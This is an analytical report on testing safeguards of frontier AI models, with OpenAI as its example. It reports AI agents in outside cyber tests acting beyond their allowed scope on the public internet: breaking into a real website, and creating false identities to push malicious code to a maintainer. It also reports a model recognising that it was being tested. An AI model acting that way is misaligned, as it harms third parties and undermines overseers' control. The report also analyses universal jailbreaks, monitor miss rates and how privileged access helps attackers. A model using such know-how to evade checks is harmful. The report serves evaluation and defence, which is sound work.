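A monitor that misses nothing in a sample may still miss some dangerous answers. If it missed 5% of them, the chance of seeing no misses in 58 random cases would be 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5%. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to about 5%. When a sample has no misses, the rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases, and 3/58 gives 5.2%. A 5% miss rate across all 277 successes would mean about 14 dangerous answers getting past the monitor.

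This calculation assumes a random sample, but OpenAI took the same number of cases from each type. If one type accounted for most of the 277 successes, ten examples would be weak evidence about the other successes of that type. Ten clean cases from a single type cannot rule out a miss rate as high as 26% for that type.

At the two upper figures, a success rate of 0.98% and a monitor that misses 5% of successes, an attacker would get a dangerous answer roughly once in 2,000 attempts. Gray Swan's participants were blocked once every four messages on average, so 2,000 attempts of at least one message each would mean about 500 blocks. Whether the attacker succeeds then depends mostly on how quickly OpenAI bans accounts and how easily the attacker can open new ones. Someone who already knew a working method would need far fewer attempts and meet fewer blocks.

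### Multiplying the layers

Before launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI measured each layer of its safeguards separately. The results include recall, the share of relevant content that a filter catches, and precision, the share of flagged content that is relevant.

| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Challenging prompts from red teamers | 0.879 of responses safe |
| Refusal training | Filtered high-risk prompts resembling production traffic | 0.969 of responses safe |
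| Topical classifier | Material representing production traffic | Recall 0.960, precision 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Past jailbreaks and borderline cases | Recall 0.838, precision 0.647 |

These results can be combined into a rough estimate of how much dangerous material gets through, provided the filters' measured detection rates hold for the unsafe responses to the red teamers' prompts. The model responded unsafely to 12.1% of those prompts. The filters block an unsafe response only if the classifier flags it as biology and the monitor then flags it as dangerous. The chance of both is 0.960 × 0.838, or 0.804, which leaves 19.6% of unsafe responses unblocked. Multiplying 12.1% by 19.6% suggests that about 2.4% of the prompts would produce a dangerous answer that reaches the user.

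A failure by either the classifier or the monitor is enough to let an answer through, so multiplying the three failure rates (12.1%, 4.0% and 16.2%) gives 0.08%, which is 30 times too low. Multiplying all three would be correct only if both filters had a separate chance to catch every answer.

Even the 2.4% figure holds only if the layers fail independently. An attack that disguises a biological request might get past both the model and the classifier for the same reason. The separate measurements can't rule out the worst case, in which the filters miss every answer the model gets wrong and the full 12.1% gets through, or the best case, in which the filters catch all of those answers and nothing gets through.

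The test sets also differ. OpenAI measured the classifier on material resembling ordinary traffic, in which few people disguise their questions, so its recall against attackers may be lower than 0.960. It tested the monitor partly on jailbreaks that had defeated an earlier version, so the monitor's recall on easier material may be higher than 0.838. The filters also check each turn of a conversation at several points, and a second check may catch what the first missed.

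The calculation is more useful for deciding which layer to improve. Under the same assumptions, a perfect classifier would reduce the 2.4% only to 2.0%, while raising the monitor's recall to 0.95 would reduce it to 1.1%. The precision figures reflect how the filters affect legitimate users, whose content can be flagged by mistake. On the monitor's difficult test set, 35% of what it flagged should have been allowed. OpenAI accepted such errors to catch more dangerous material.

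GPT-5 used the same filters, and OpenAI tested its refusal training on the same two kinds of prompt. GPT-5 responded safely to a larger share of the red teamers' prompts than the agent did (92.1% vs. 87.9%), but to a slightly smaller share of the production-like prompts (95.7% vs. 96.9%). OpenAI did not publish sample sizes for these sets, so the smaller difference may be due to chance. A developer could have made either model look safer by reporting results from only one of the two sets.

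### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

Suppose an attacker needs the model's help with five steps, and an attack on any one step has a 20% chance of success. If the attacker has one attempt at each step and the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting through all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If a single attack works on either all five steps or none, the chance is 20%, more than 600 times as high. The attack success rate for individual requests is 20% in both cases, so evaluators cannot use it to tell which kind of weakness a system has.

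Testers can find out whether an attack works more broadly by trying it on requests they did not use while developing it. OpenAI's bug bounty similarly asks researchers for one strategy that completes every step in a series.

Retries make the difference much smaller. With ten independent attempts at each step, the attacker's chance of passing any one step rises to 89%, and of passing all five to 57%. Ten attempts with the universal attack would give an 89% chance of at least one success. Separate weaknesses therefore protect a system only if something limits the number of attempts, which is the purpose of account bans in OpenAI's design. An attacker without a universal jailbreak may need up to fifty attempts instead of ten, and the developer has a chance to notice each one.

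UK AISI found one jailbreak that evaded every layer of GPT-5's safeguards. When OpenAI published the system card, it was patching the jailbreak and said that, in practice, anyone developing it would have triggered numerous flags and eventually been banned. OpenAI also reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger and that, by the end, universal attacks required sophisticated techniques and many flagged messages to develop. This argument applies well to someone who discovers an attack, but it is less convincing about people who receive a finished one, because they can skip the trial and error that generates most of the flags.

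UK AISI later needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every malicious query OpenAI supplied. GPT-5's API campaign took 127 hours per useful finding, but the difference does not show that GPT-5.5 was less safe, because the tests covered different subjects and used different testers, and one success is weak evidence of how long the next would take. OpenAI updated the safeguards afterwards, but UK AISI could not verify the final configuration.

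In biology, OpenAI's experts could still make the GPT-5.5 model itself fail with persistent attacks, but a separate safety classifier identified the important jailbreaks. The system card omits the number of testers, hours and attempts for these campaigns, so readers cannot calculate any of the rates they can for GPT-5.

### Attack budgets in the GPT-6 Astra tests

Some of the jailbreak results OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra account for repeated attempts. Automated attackers probe the model over several turns and adapt to its answers. They get *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in all of them. A model that resisted 99% of independent attempts would pass only 37% of the time if attackers got 100 attempts.

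Astra did better on this test than earlier models. The attackers were quite different from those OpenAI had used to train it, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from Astra learning to recognise particular attacks. However, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that protect the model in production.

OpenAI also uses a fixed set of attack prompts, which can make comparisons between models misleading. It generated the prompts by instructing attacker models to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to do badly. In any test built from a previous model's failures, the new model can look better simply because nobody selected the attacks to defeat it. OpenAI drew half of the prompts from an attacker that had not contributed to Astra's training, which guards against memorised attacks but does not remove the older models' disadvantage.

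Resistance rates close to 100% need the same arithmetic as low attack success rates. In OpenAI's tests of indirect prompt injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That gain of less than four percentage points cut the failure rate from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of what it was. Over 100 independent attempts, an attacker's chance of at least one success would fall from 98% to 19%.

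In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks. Without one, each campaign uses its own definition of a serious finding. The 16 high-scoring submissions on ChatGPT agent exceeded internal thresholds on a rubric, while the three useful reports on GPT-5 contained answers that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing a weapon, so readers cannot use the two counts to judge which product was safer.

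## Judging independence, access and the version tested

Readers of a system card also need to know who controlled each test, what access the testers had, and whether the testers used the version that the developer released. Without this information, it is hard to decide how much weight to give an expert panel's rating or a red team's failure to break a safeguard.

### Who chose the questions and who paid

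OpenAI lets outside laboratories use their own methods when they evaluate a model independently, but it keeps more control over tests of its safeguards. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI supplied the biological queries that UK AISI and CAISI used in their attacks, and the red teamers with PhDs chose from rubrics that followed OpenAI's threat model.

Supplying the queries means that fewer people see the hazardous questions and that testers spend their time on requests that would matter to an attacker. But the queries may miss the same threats as the safeguards. The agent's safeguards all rely on one classification of biological content. If that classification left out some kind of dangerous help, queries based on the same threat model would probably leave it out too, and the red team could report that the safeguards held without having tested the gap. Outside testers can reduce this risk by writing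 some of the queries themselves.

OpenAI also made the final decision on what counted as a failure, since it judged whether the agent's high-scoring submissions contained content that its policy allows. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that some experts may disagree with the policy, because experts do not fully agree about dual-use technology. A count of failures is more convincing if specialists outside the company did the scoring.

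OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, either directly or with credits for using its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable findings, but an assessor who hopes for work on the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Declining payment does not entirely solve the problem, because unpaid assessors also need OpenAI's permission to see the next model early.

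### Who could stop publication

OpenAI's third-party assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish about their assessments. Under the contract excerpts it released in November 2025, testers may use their work for research and academic publication only if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information without permission, and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own work product and the terms of the contract.

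One excerpt contains exceptions that end confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and let researchers publish non-commercial work on results from a version OpenAI has released publicly. The publishing exception is of little use to an expert panel, because the public does not get the helpful-only model. A red team could try to repeat its attacks on the released product, but it would still need permission because OpenAI forbids users to bypass its safeguards.

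OpenAI argues that non-disclosure agreements let it share information it would otherwise withhold, and says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In biology, review also matters because a careless report could help an attacker. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have published reports after such a review. OpenAI's system cards also include unflattering results, such as UK AISI's bypass of every layer of GPT-5's safeguards.

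The main objection is that requiring written approval amounts to a veto. OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, but the published clause does not limit refusals to those grounds. Some critical findings have been published, so OpenAI does not block all criticism. Readers can't tell whether it has blocked any, because they never see unapproved reports, and the authors may not be free to mention them.

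OpenAI also has the final say over what its system cards include about outside tests, according to its answers to a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. Some cards contain excerpts agreed with the evaluator, while others contain OpenAI's own summary, which the evaluator sees before release. The evaluator's own report is therefore better evidence of what the evaluator concluded, and a reader who has both should compare them.

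A developer can also delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix flaws before findings are published. This is sensible for a jailbreak, since publishing it before it is fixed would help attackers, but a delay without a deadline could have the same effect as a veto.

OpenAI agreed to better terms for a pilot in November 2026. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The blogger thezvi quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding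 is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say if OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Critics still consider the pilot too restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of assessors' teams and choose which employees they speak to. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations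 and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

These restrictions matter most when the purpose is to investigate how a company trains and supervises its models, as in the pilot. A biology panel or a red team can do much of its work without interviewing staff. Apollo's publication terms may not apply to those tests.

### What access the testers had

In the same survey, Future of Life Institute asked what access outside evaluators had before o3's release. OpenAI answered that some had helpful-only models and some had models without safety filters. The longest continuous access lasted more than two weeks, and evaluators had higher usage limits than ordinary customers. OpenAI did not select the form's two deeper levels of access, fine-tuning without safety checks and direct access to the model's weights or internal activations. Someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model,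 so even a capable expert panel may test less than such an attacker could do.

Reasoning traces, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, can show testers why a model behaved as it did. OpenAI reports that in one of METR's tests, GPT-5 correctly named the test it was taking in its reasoning trace. A tester who saw only the final answer would not have known that the model had recognised the test.

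METR also asked OpenAI for background information that it could not get from the model. OpenAI told it, for example, that nobody had directly trained GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning and that the company knew of no technique that would drastically improve the model's performance. METR considered such assurances important to its conclusions and said they made it much more confident than it had been in earlier pre-release evaluations. However, this means its conclusions depend partly on statements by the company whose model it was evaluating.

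Red teaming benefits most from access to the safeguards themselves. UK AISI could read OpenAI's biological content policy and the monitor's design and reasoning. It could therefore see why the system blocked a message and adjust its next attempt, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only that the message was blocked.

Suppose an outsider has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, and reading the monitor's reasoning raises a tester's chance to 10%. If the company bans accounts after 20 attempts, the outsider has an 18% chance of succeeding before the ban and the tester has an 88% chance. If bans are also switched off for the tester, the tester will almost certainly succeed eventually. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much such access helps.

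When testers with privileged access find no attacks, the result is more reassuring because they had every advantage. An attack they do find is harder to interpret, since an outsider might need ten times as long to find it, or never find it at all. This gap between testers and outsiders largely disappears if someone gives the outsider the finished attack.

Developers could estimate how much privileged information helps a red team by giving a second team the same requests and budget without that information. If the first team succeeds in ten hours and the second finds nothing in a hundred, the safeguards have a flaw that outsiders would struggle to find. A developer that runs only the second test may never learn of it.

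### Whether the public received the tested system

UK AISI and the PhD red teamers attacked prototypes of ChatGPT agent's safeguards. In the system card, published on launch day, OpenAI wrote that it had patched UK AISI's seven universal attacks and would share the updated system with the institute for further testing. Readers that day therefore had to rely on OpenAI's own claim that the fixes worked.

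Results from testing a prototype can understate the safety of the released system if developers repair weaknesses after the test. They can also overstate it, because late changes to the model or product can create weaknesses that no tester has seen. Developers can deal with both problems by freezing the launch version for a few days and asking outside testers to repeat their strongest attacks on it.

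Expert probing has the same problem. Partway through SecureBio's tests, the agent began to give quicker, less thorough answers, which lowered its scores on two of them. OpenAI's card does not specify which behaviour users received at launch, so those scores could underestimate the released agent. Testers can catch such changes by rerunning a few control questions each day, and using a fixed model version would prevent many of them.

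A company may also reuse a safeguard in a new product without testing it again. GPT-5 used the same filters as the agent, so OpenAI reprinted the agent's results instead of retesting the filters. But GPT-5 was the first model that OpenAI both treated as High in biology and offered through its API, where OpenAI may not know who the end users are. The filters might work equally well there, but account bans are harder to apply, which is partly why OpenAI introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each end user. The red teams that attacked GPT-5 through the API provided more relevant evidence than the agent's old results. After FAR.AI reported weaknesses, OpenAI said it was addressing some of them and would strengthen the system after deployment, so the released system was still changing.

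Even a test of the exact launch version becomes outdated. To protect users against prompt injection, OpenAI launched the agent with memory disabled and network access limited, and said it might reconsider these restrictions. A reader who consults the card months later needs to check which restrictions are still in place.

### Risks that arise before release

METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 before its launch. It concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, strategically mislead or sabotage its developers, or be capable of rogue replication (copying itself and operating outside human control). METR also criticized the timing of its access, in a comment that OpenAI included in the system card. It said that these risks also arise when a company uses a model internally or someone steals its weights, so if it had found a serious one, the best time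 to act would already have passed by the time it received access.

A test shortly before launch is early enough for much biological misuse, since the public can't use the model until launch. Theft is an exception, because the helpful-only version that expert panels test exists before launch and would be especially dangerous if stolen. OpenAI has separate security controls to prevent its theft, but neither an expert panel nor a red team attacking the public product tests those controls.

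METR recommends making these assessments before or during training, with a margin for further progress. It judged that its conclusions about GPT-5 would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. An expert panel could allow a similar margin by asking which of the model's remaining errors protect the public and whether the next model is likely to correct them.

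The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports METR's argument because the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, not customers misusing a product. OpenAI's November pilot brings outsiders in earlier. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. But Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged the work would be narrower than METR had proposed.

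### Incidents during outside cyber tests

Evaluators lower a model's safeguards to measure its abilities, so they need other ways to prevent it from causing harm during the test. On 4 August 2026 OpenAI described two incidents in which these precautions failed. In both, models were supposed to attack simulated targets but acted on the public internet.

| | UK AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Deliberately enabled so that agents could download tools | Enabled by mistake |
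| Instructions | Attack only the simulated networks, with no rules for using the internet | Find hidden information in a simulation, with no internet access |
| What OpenAI's models did | GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions involving outside accounts and services | A model broke into a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name |
| Known harm | None found | None found beyond the website's own data |

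UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the permitted scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created false identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

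These counts allow only a rough comparison of the two models. The runs were not independent, because agents found and reused material that others had left online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not complete the task within the rules. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the rule-breaking, which also happened in runs where agents had the instructions they needed.

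The activity began on 25 July, and UK AISI discovered the incident on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. It had general security monitoring but no system designed to track the evaluation as it ran.

Irregular's problem was much rarer. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At one in 10,000, an evaluation with 5,000 independent simulations would have a 39% chance of at least one incident. Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete its evaluations. Its logs are also hard to monitor because the models are supposed to act like attackers, so most of their legitimate actions look suspicious.

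UK AISI and Irregular both changed their procedures. UK AISI is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls, and its evaluators must now justify internet access each time. It is also checking that agents can complete tasks by the intended route, and auditing past evaluations. Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review and created a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. OpenAI promised to review how it approves internet access and the lowering of safeguards, and what it expects from testers on isolation, monitoring and incident reporting.

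These changes could make new capability scores harder to compare with old ones. Irregular argues that some scenarios become less realistic without the internet, because real attackers use it. If a new model is tested under tighter network controls and scores lower than its predecessor, the controls may be the cause. Evaluators should therefore report what internet access each model had and rerun the older model under the new conditions.

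Red teams usually leave the safeguards on, so their tests carry less of this risk, although testers sometimes switch off individual layers. In biology, evaluators also have to protect the helpful-only model and any hazardous answers it gives. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, worked with specialists on a matrix that relates the risks of outside testing to the type of access testers receive.

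### What laws and codes require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate those models and to conduct and document adversarial testing. It doesn't require providers to hire outsiders. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories, including OpenAI, commit to using qualified independent evaluators alongside their own teams, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find suitable evaluators. The Code also sets standards for the access that evaluators need.

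California requires large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their mitigations. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators took part, but they can comply without using any.

The AI Act's adversarial testing is close to red teaming, and capability evaluations under the Code could include probing by subject-matter experts. But none of these rules specifically requires a panel of specialists to test a helpful-only model. OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

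## Combining the two results in a deployment decision

Developers who use expert probing and then red teaming learn which safeguards a model needs and whether those safeguards are good enough. Whoever is responsible for the launch then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI used to shorten this sequence by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model. In the change log of its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI calls that a "flawed approach". A protected model can fail a capability test simply by refusing direct questions, so failing is weak evidence that it would withstand an attack. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately.

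### How each test informs the other

For ChatGPT agent, the experts first built a threat model that included dozens of techniques an attacker could use in developing a weapon. OpenAI then based its red-team rubrics on the paths to a weapon in that model. A high score therefore meant that a tester had obtained something the experts already considered useful to an attacker.

A subject-matter expert then guided the scoring of the red teamers' submissions, and biology experts labelled the examples OpenAI used to test its reasoning monitor. Prompts from the red teaming campaign were also used to test refusal training. On that test, o4-mini, a model OpenAI had not treated as High, scored ten percentage points lower than the agent.

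Attack transcripts can also show that the expert panel did not elicit the model's best answers. If red teamers obtain a more useful answer than any the panel saw, the developer should reopen the capability assessment as well as repair the safeguard.

OpenAI combined the two tests more directly when it assessed GPT-6 Astra's cyber safeguards. Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks that gave access to prohibited help. To rate a jailbreak's severity, testers would use it while running ExploitBench and see how much of Astra's skill remained. In this benchmark, models turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some jailbreaks make a model less competent. FAR.AI's possible bypass of GPT-5's safeguards, for example, came with much worse output.

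None of the four outside organisations found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI found new jailbreaks through its own automated searches and added mitigations for them. These searches could use Astra's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, and one measured part of the automated red teaming used about 200,000 GPU-hours. The outside organisations' null result is therefore weak evidence that a well-resourced attacker would find nothing.

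### Who decides at OpenAI

The *Preparedness Framework* divides the decision among several bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company.

| Stage | Who acts | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report | SAG reviews the test results | Threshold crossed, threshold not crossed, or a deeper investigation |
| Safeguards Report | SAG reviews the protections and the residual risk | Recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or call for stronger safeguards or different deployment conditions |
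| Final decision | The chief executive or a delegate | Accept the residual risk and deploy, or not |
| Oversight | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Request reports, review the decision or reverse it |

Expert probing is optional. Every covered model first goes through automated tests, each with an indicative threshold (a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level). If no score crosses its threshold, SAG may conclude, without consulting a panel, that the model is not High. If SAG wants more evidence, it can ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, which may include expert testing or a laboratory study. If the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, the experts who would recognise it might therefore never test the model.

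The Safeguards Report has to list the ways severe harm could happen, match each to particular safeguards, give evidence that those safeguards work, assess the residual risk, and state any notable limitations. OpenAI notes that the two reports parallel a practice in Anthropic's equivalent framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

SAG also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. A rival's release does not change the High threshold in biology. But if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own safeguard requirements, provided it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change and remains more protective than the rival.

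SAG can only make recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints SAG's members for one-year terms, can decide without the group's participation, and makes the final decision to accept residual risk. The board committee is the only body in the process that can overrule leadership.

### ChatGPT agent, from evidence to release

The capability evidence for ChatGPT agent did not all point the same way.

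| Evidence | Reason for concern | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Above the average human score of 40% | No better than earlier models |
| Open-ended protocol questions | Best of the models tested | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | Above the 80th-percentile PhD scientist | Below the experts' consensus answers |
| SecureBio's assessment | Partial success at evading a control on access to pathogens | About level with o3 where online research did not help |
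| Expert deep dives | Near expert level on knowledge tasks | Errors that could cost a user months |
| Novel-design campaign | Good synthesis of published work | No significant uplift in designing new threats |

SAG recommended treating the agent as High, although nobody had shown that it crossed the threshold. OpenAI's argument about small gains is persuasive, because a developer that requires proof at each launch may cross the threshold without ever finding that proof. Proof would also have taken a long time to get, and even the later laboratory trial of novices was too imprecise to show that OpenAI had been wrong to take precautions.

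OpenAI then wrote an internal Safeguards Report and published a summary in the system card. The company made three claims, about robustness, enforcement and access control. The robustness claim was that users "cannot cause severe harm" through the pathways in the threat model while the safeguards are in place. Later in the card, OpenAI acknowledges that someone might discover a universal jailbreak after launch. The decision must therefore have rested on a weaker claim, that such a discovery was unlikely and that OpenAI could respond before it led to severe harm.

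SAG found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and OpenAI launched the agent. The card does not describe leadership's decision or any review by the board committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone above SAG questioned the finding or asked for changes.

### Whether the grounds for accepting the remaining risk hold up

OpenAI said it accepted the risk of an unknown universal jailbreak because it expected such jailbreaks to be hard to discover and expected bans to deter or stop people who looked for them. It also planned to use a bug bounty and other monitoring to learn of public discoveries, and then to patch those jailbreaks quickly.

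UK AISI found its seven universal attacks with the help of information that outsiders lack, which supports the claim that finding them takes skill. This is weaker evidence that few attacks remained. UK AISI also completely bypassed the safeguards of GPT-5, a different model with the same filters, which suggests that similar attacks on the agent may still have been undiscovered at launch.

OpenAI's enforcement process caught every active red teamer during a two-day test, but a banned attacker can open another account. The framework suggests measuring how many accounts red teamers can create without detection. The card gives no result from such a test.

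Researchers could join the bug bounty only by invitation or application. The bounty is useful for finding universal jailbreaks, the kind of attack OpenAI feared most. However, a malicious person who finds one has no reason to report it, so the bounty helps only if an honest researcher finds the same attack.

OpenAI also uses rapid patching. It watches social media and its own traffic for jailbreaks, and its remediation team checks whether an attack can be reproduced, updates the automated safeguards and decides whether the model needs retraining. This should work well against a jailbreak that spreads publicly, because an attacker who needs weeks of help would lose access once OpenAI patched the jailbreak.

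It works less well against an attacker who keeps the jailbreak secret. Suppose that attacker needs six weeks of help, and OpenAI has an independent 30% chance each week of noticing and cutting off access. The attacker's chance of lasting all six weeks is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If the weekly chance of detection is only 10%, it rises to 53%. An attacker who needed only one week would succeed 70% of the time at the higher detection rate and 90% at the lower one. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published a detection rate to use instead.

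OpenAI cited the novice study as evidence against another danger, that users might collect harmless-looking answers across several sessions and combine them. The study is poor evidence for this because the novices took a single one-hour quiz with the agent and had little opportunity to collect information over time.

OpenAI accepted three further risks with less evidence. Its content policy might misclassify some dangerous material, but OpenAI considered the policy conservative. Users might briefly see prohibited information in a summary of the agent's work before the filters blocked the final answer, but OpenAI believed these glimpses would rarely be detailed enough to matter. It also relied on strict vetting to limit the risk from its planned trusted access programme.

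The main grounds all depend on an attacker needing weeks or months. If that assumption is correct, the overall case is reasonable even though each part is incomplete. If a more capable model could give an attacker the same help in a few days, most of these grounds would weaken at the same time. OpenAI says it will revisit its assumptions about attackers as conditions change. Expert panels could help by estimating how long an attacker would need access to each new model.

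### GPT-5 and classification as a precaution

OpenAI also treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High without definitive evidence. It had based the agent's classification on gradual improvement over earlier models, but its reason for GPT-5 was mainly organisational. It wanted to be ready for later models that might clearly cross the threshold.

A precautionary classification lets developers start protecting a model before they settle a difficult scientific question, and find faults in the safeguards while mistakes do less harm. It also takes some pressure off experts, because their uncertain estimate of novice uplift no longer decides whether the model gets any protection.

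But the label becomes less informative, because readers cannot tell whether a model is rated High because OpenAI found a dangerous ability, suspected one or wanted practice. The safeguards also inconvenience legitimate users. SecureBio's tests suggest that Astra's safeguarded version turned away 4.7% of harmless biology requests, compared with about 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI has been less cautious about the Critical threshold in biology than about the High threshold, where it did not require proof before taking precautions. It concluded that it need not treat Astra as Critical because the model stayed below the indicative threshold on all four of its current Critical tests. The difference is understandable because Critical safeguards apply during development and are far more disruptive. Even so, OpenAI describes the Critical thresholds as preliminary, and it set three of them partly from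 a survey of 14 outside experts, so interpreting the scores also depends on expert judgement.

Precaution should therefore be temporary where possible. OpenAI says further laboratory studies may change its conclusion that Astra should be treated as High in biology. Without such studies, a developer would have little basis for removing the safeguards or for knowing when they had become inadequate.

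### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A developer expects 20 serious would-be attackers a year to try its new model. Its expert panel and a small novice trial suggest that unrestricted help would raise each attacker's chance of success by half a percentage point. Without safeguards, the model would cause 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 additional successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. Before testing, the developer decided to accept no more than 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years.

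Thirty red teamers then each play a separate attacker with six weeks. Six of them, or 20%, get sustained and useful help. The residual risk is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 attacks a year, which is four times the limit, so the developer cannot release the model yet.

The developer repairs the weaknesses and recruits 75 new testers, none of whom bypasses the safeguards. By the rule of three, up to 3/75, or 4%, of such attackers might still succeed. The residual risk is then at most about 0.004, so the developer can release the model. With only 30 new testers and the same result, the upper limit would have been 10% and the residual risk up to 0.01, which would not have justified release.

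Another option is to offer the model only to vetted customers. Suppose vetting lets through about one attacker every five years, or 0.2 a year, and the model refuses almost none of the vetted customers' requests. The risk is then 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001. The developer could therefore serve vetted customers while it repairs the public version, and continue to do so if the repairs fail.

The table shows the expected number of additional attacks per year if the experts' estimate is ten times lower or higher.

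| Increase in an attacker's chance of success | Release as first tested | Release after repairs | Vetted customers only | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | Release |
| 0.5 points | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.001 | Fix, retest and release |
| 5 points | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Withhold |

In the bottom row, even the vetted programme exceeds the limit, so the developer has to withhold the model unless it can improve the vetting. The choice also depends on the red team's results. In the middle row, if the retest showed that 10% of attackers still got through, the residual risk would be 0.01 and the developer would have to limit the model to vetted customers.

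The decision changes if the uplift estimate is ten times too high or too low, and errors of this size are plausible. Virologists' forecasts for the 2025 laboratory trial were far too high, and the trial could not establish whether language models helped. A developer in the middle row should therefore find out more about uplift, or act as if the true figure were near the top of the plausible range.

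Multiplying the two results also assumes that attackers who defeat the safeguards would gain no more from the model than the others, but they may well gain more. Suppose the 20% of attackers who got through the first version would each gain two percentage points from the model's help, and the rest would gain an eighth of a point. The average is still half a point, but the residual risk is 20 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.08, four times the original estimate. Organisers can check for this by asking specialists how much the answers each successful tester got from the model would help someone with that tester's skills.

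The example also ignores the benefits of release, such as faster vaccine research. A developer could include them, but it should do so openly and before it sees the results, because a developer that knows its model has exceeded the limit will be tempted to raise the limit.

### When the results conflict

The two results conflict when they imply different things about the same capability or safeguard. A model can be dangerous and also have strong safeguards, so those two findings do not conflict.

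If an expert panel finds a model unhelpful but red teamers obtain a verifiably dangerous answer from it, the answer matters more than the panel's general impression. The results are harder to interpret when experts are alarmed by the unprotected model but red teamers obtain only vague answers, because the safeguards may be working or the red teamers may have pursued the wrong things. To help tell which, the organisers can give the red team the tasks on which the experts had most success and ask the experts to judge the new answers.

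The results of two tests of Astra's biological safeguards appear to conflict. When OpenAI tested the model alone, it counted 99.8% of responses to severe requests and 97.0% of responses to dual-use requests as safe. SecureBio tested a safeguarded version, which refused only 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Evasive answers do not explain the gap, because SecureBio counted any answer that did not substantively address the prompt as a refusal.

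The two organisations probably disagree about which requests are dangerous, or used prompts of different difficulty. Specialists from both could settle this by reading the answers to the remaining 17% of requests without knowing how either side had scored them. SecureBio has noted that non-refusals vary in risk, so some may be harmless. If even a few would help an attacker, OpenAI's policy has a gap that its own tests cannot detect.

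While a conflict between the two results remains unresolved, the developer should act on the more worrying one. Delay and excessive refusals have drawbacks, but the developer can reverse them later. It may not be able to undo the harm from a premature release, especially if it has published the model's weights.

### Astra's release and the unfinished framework

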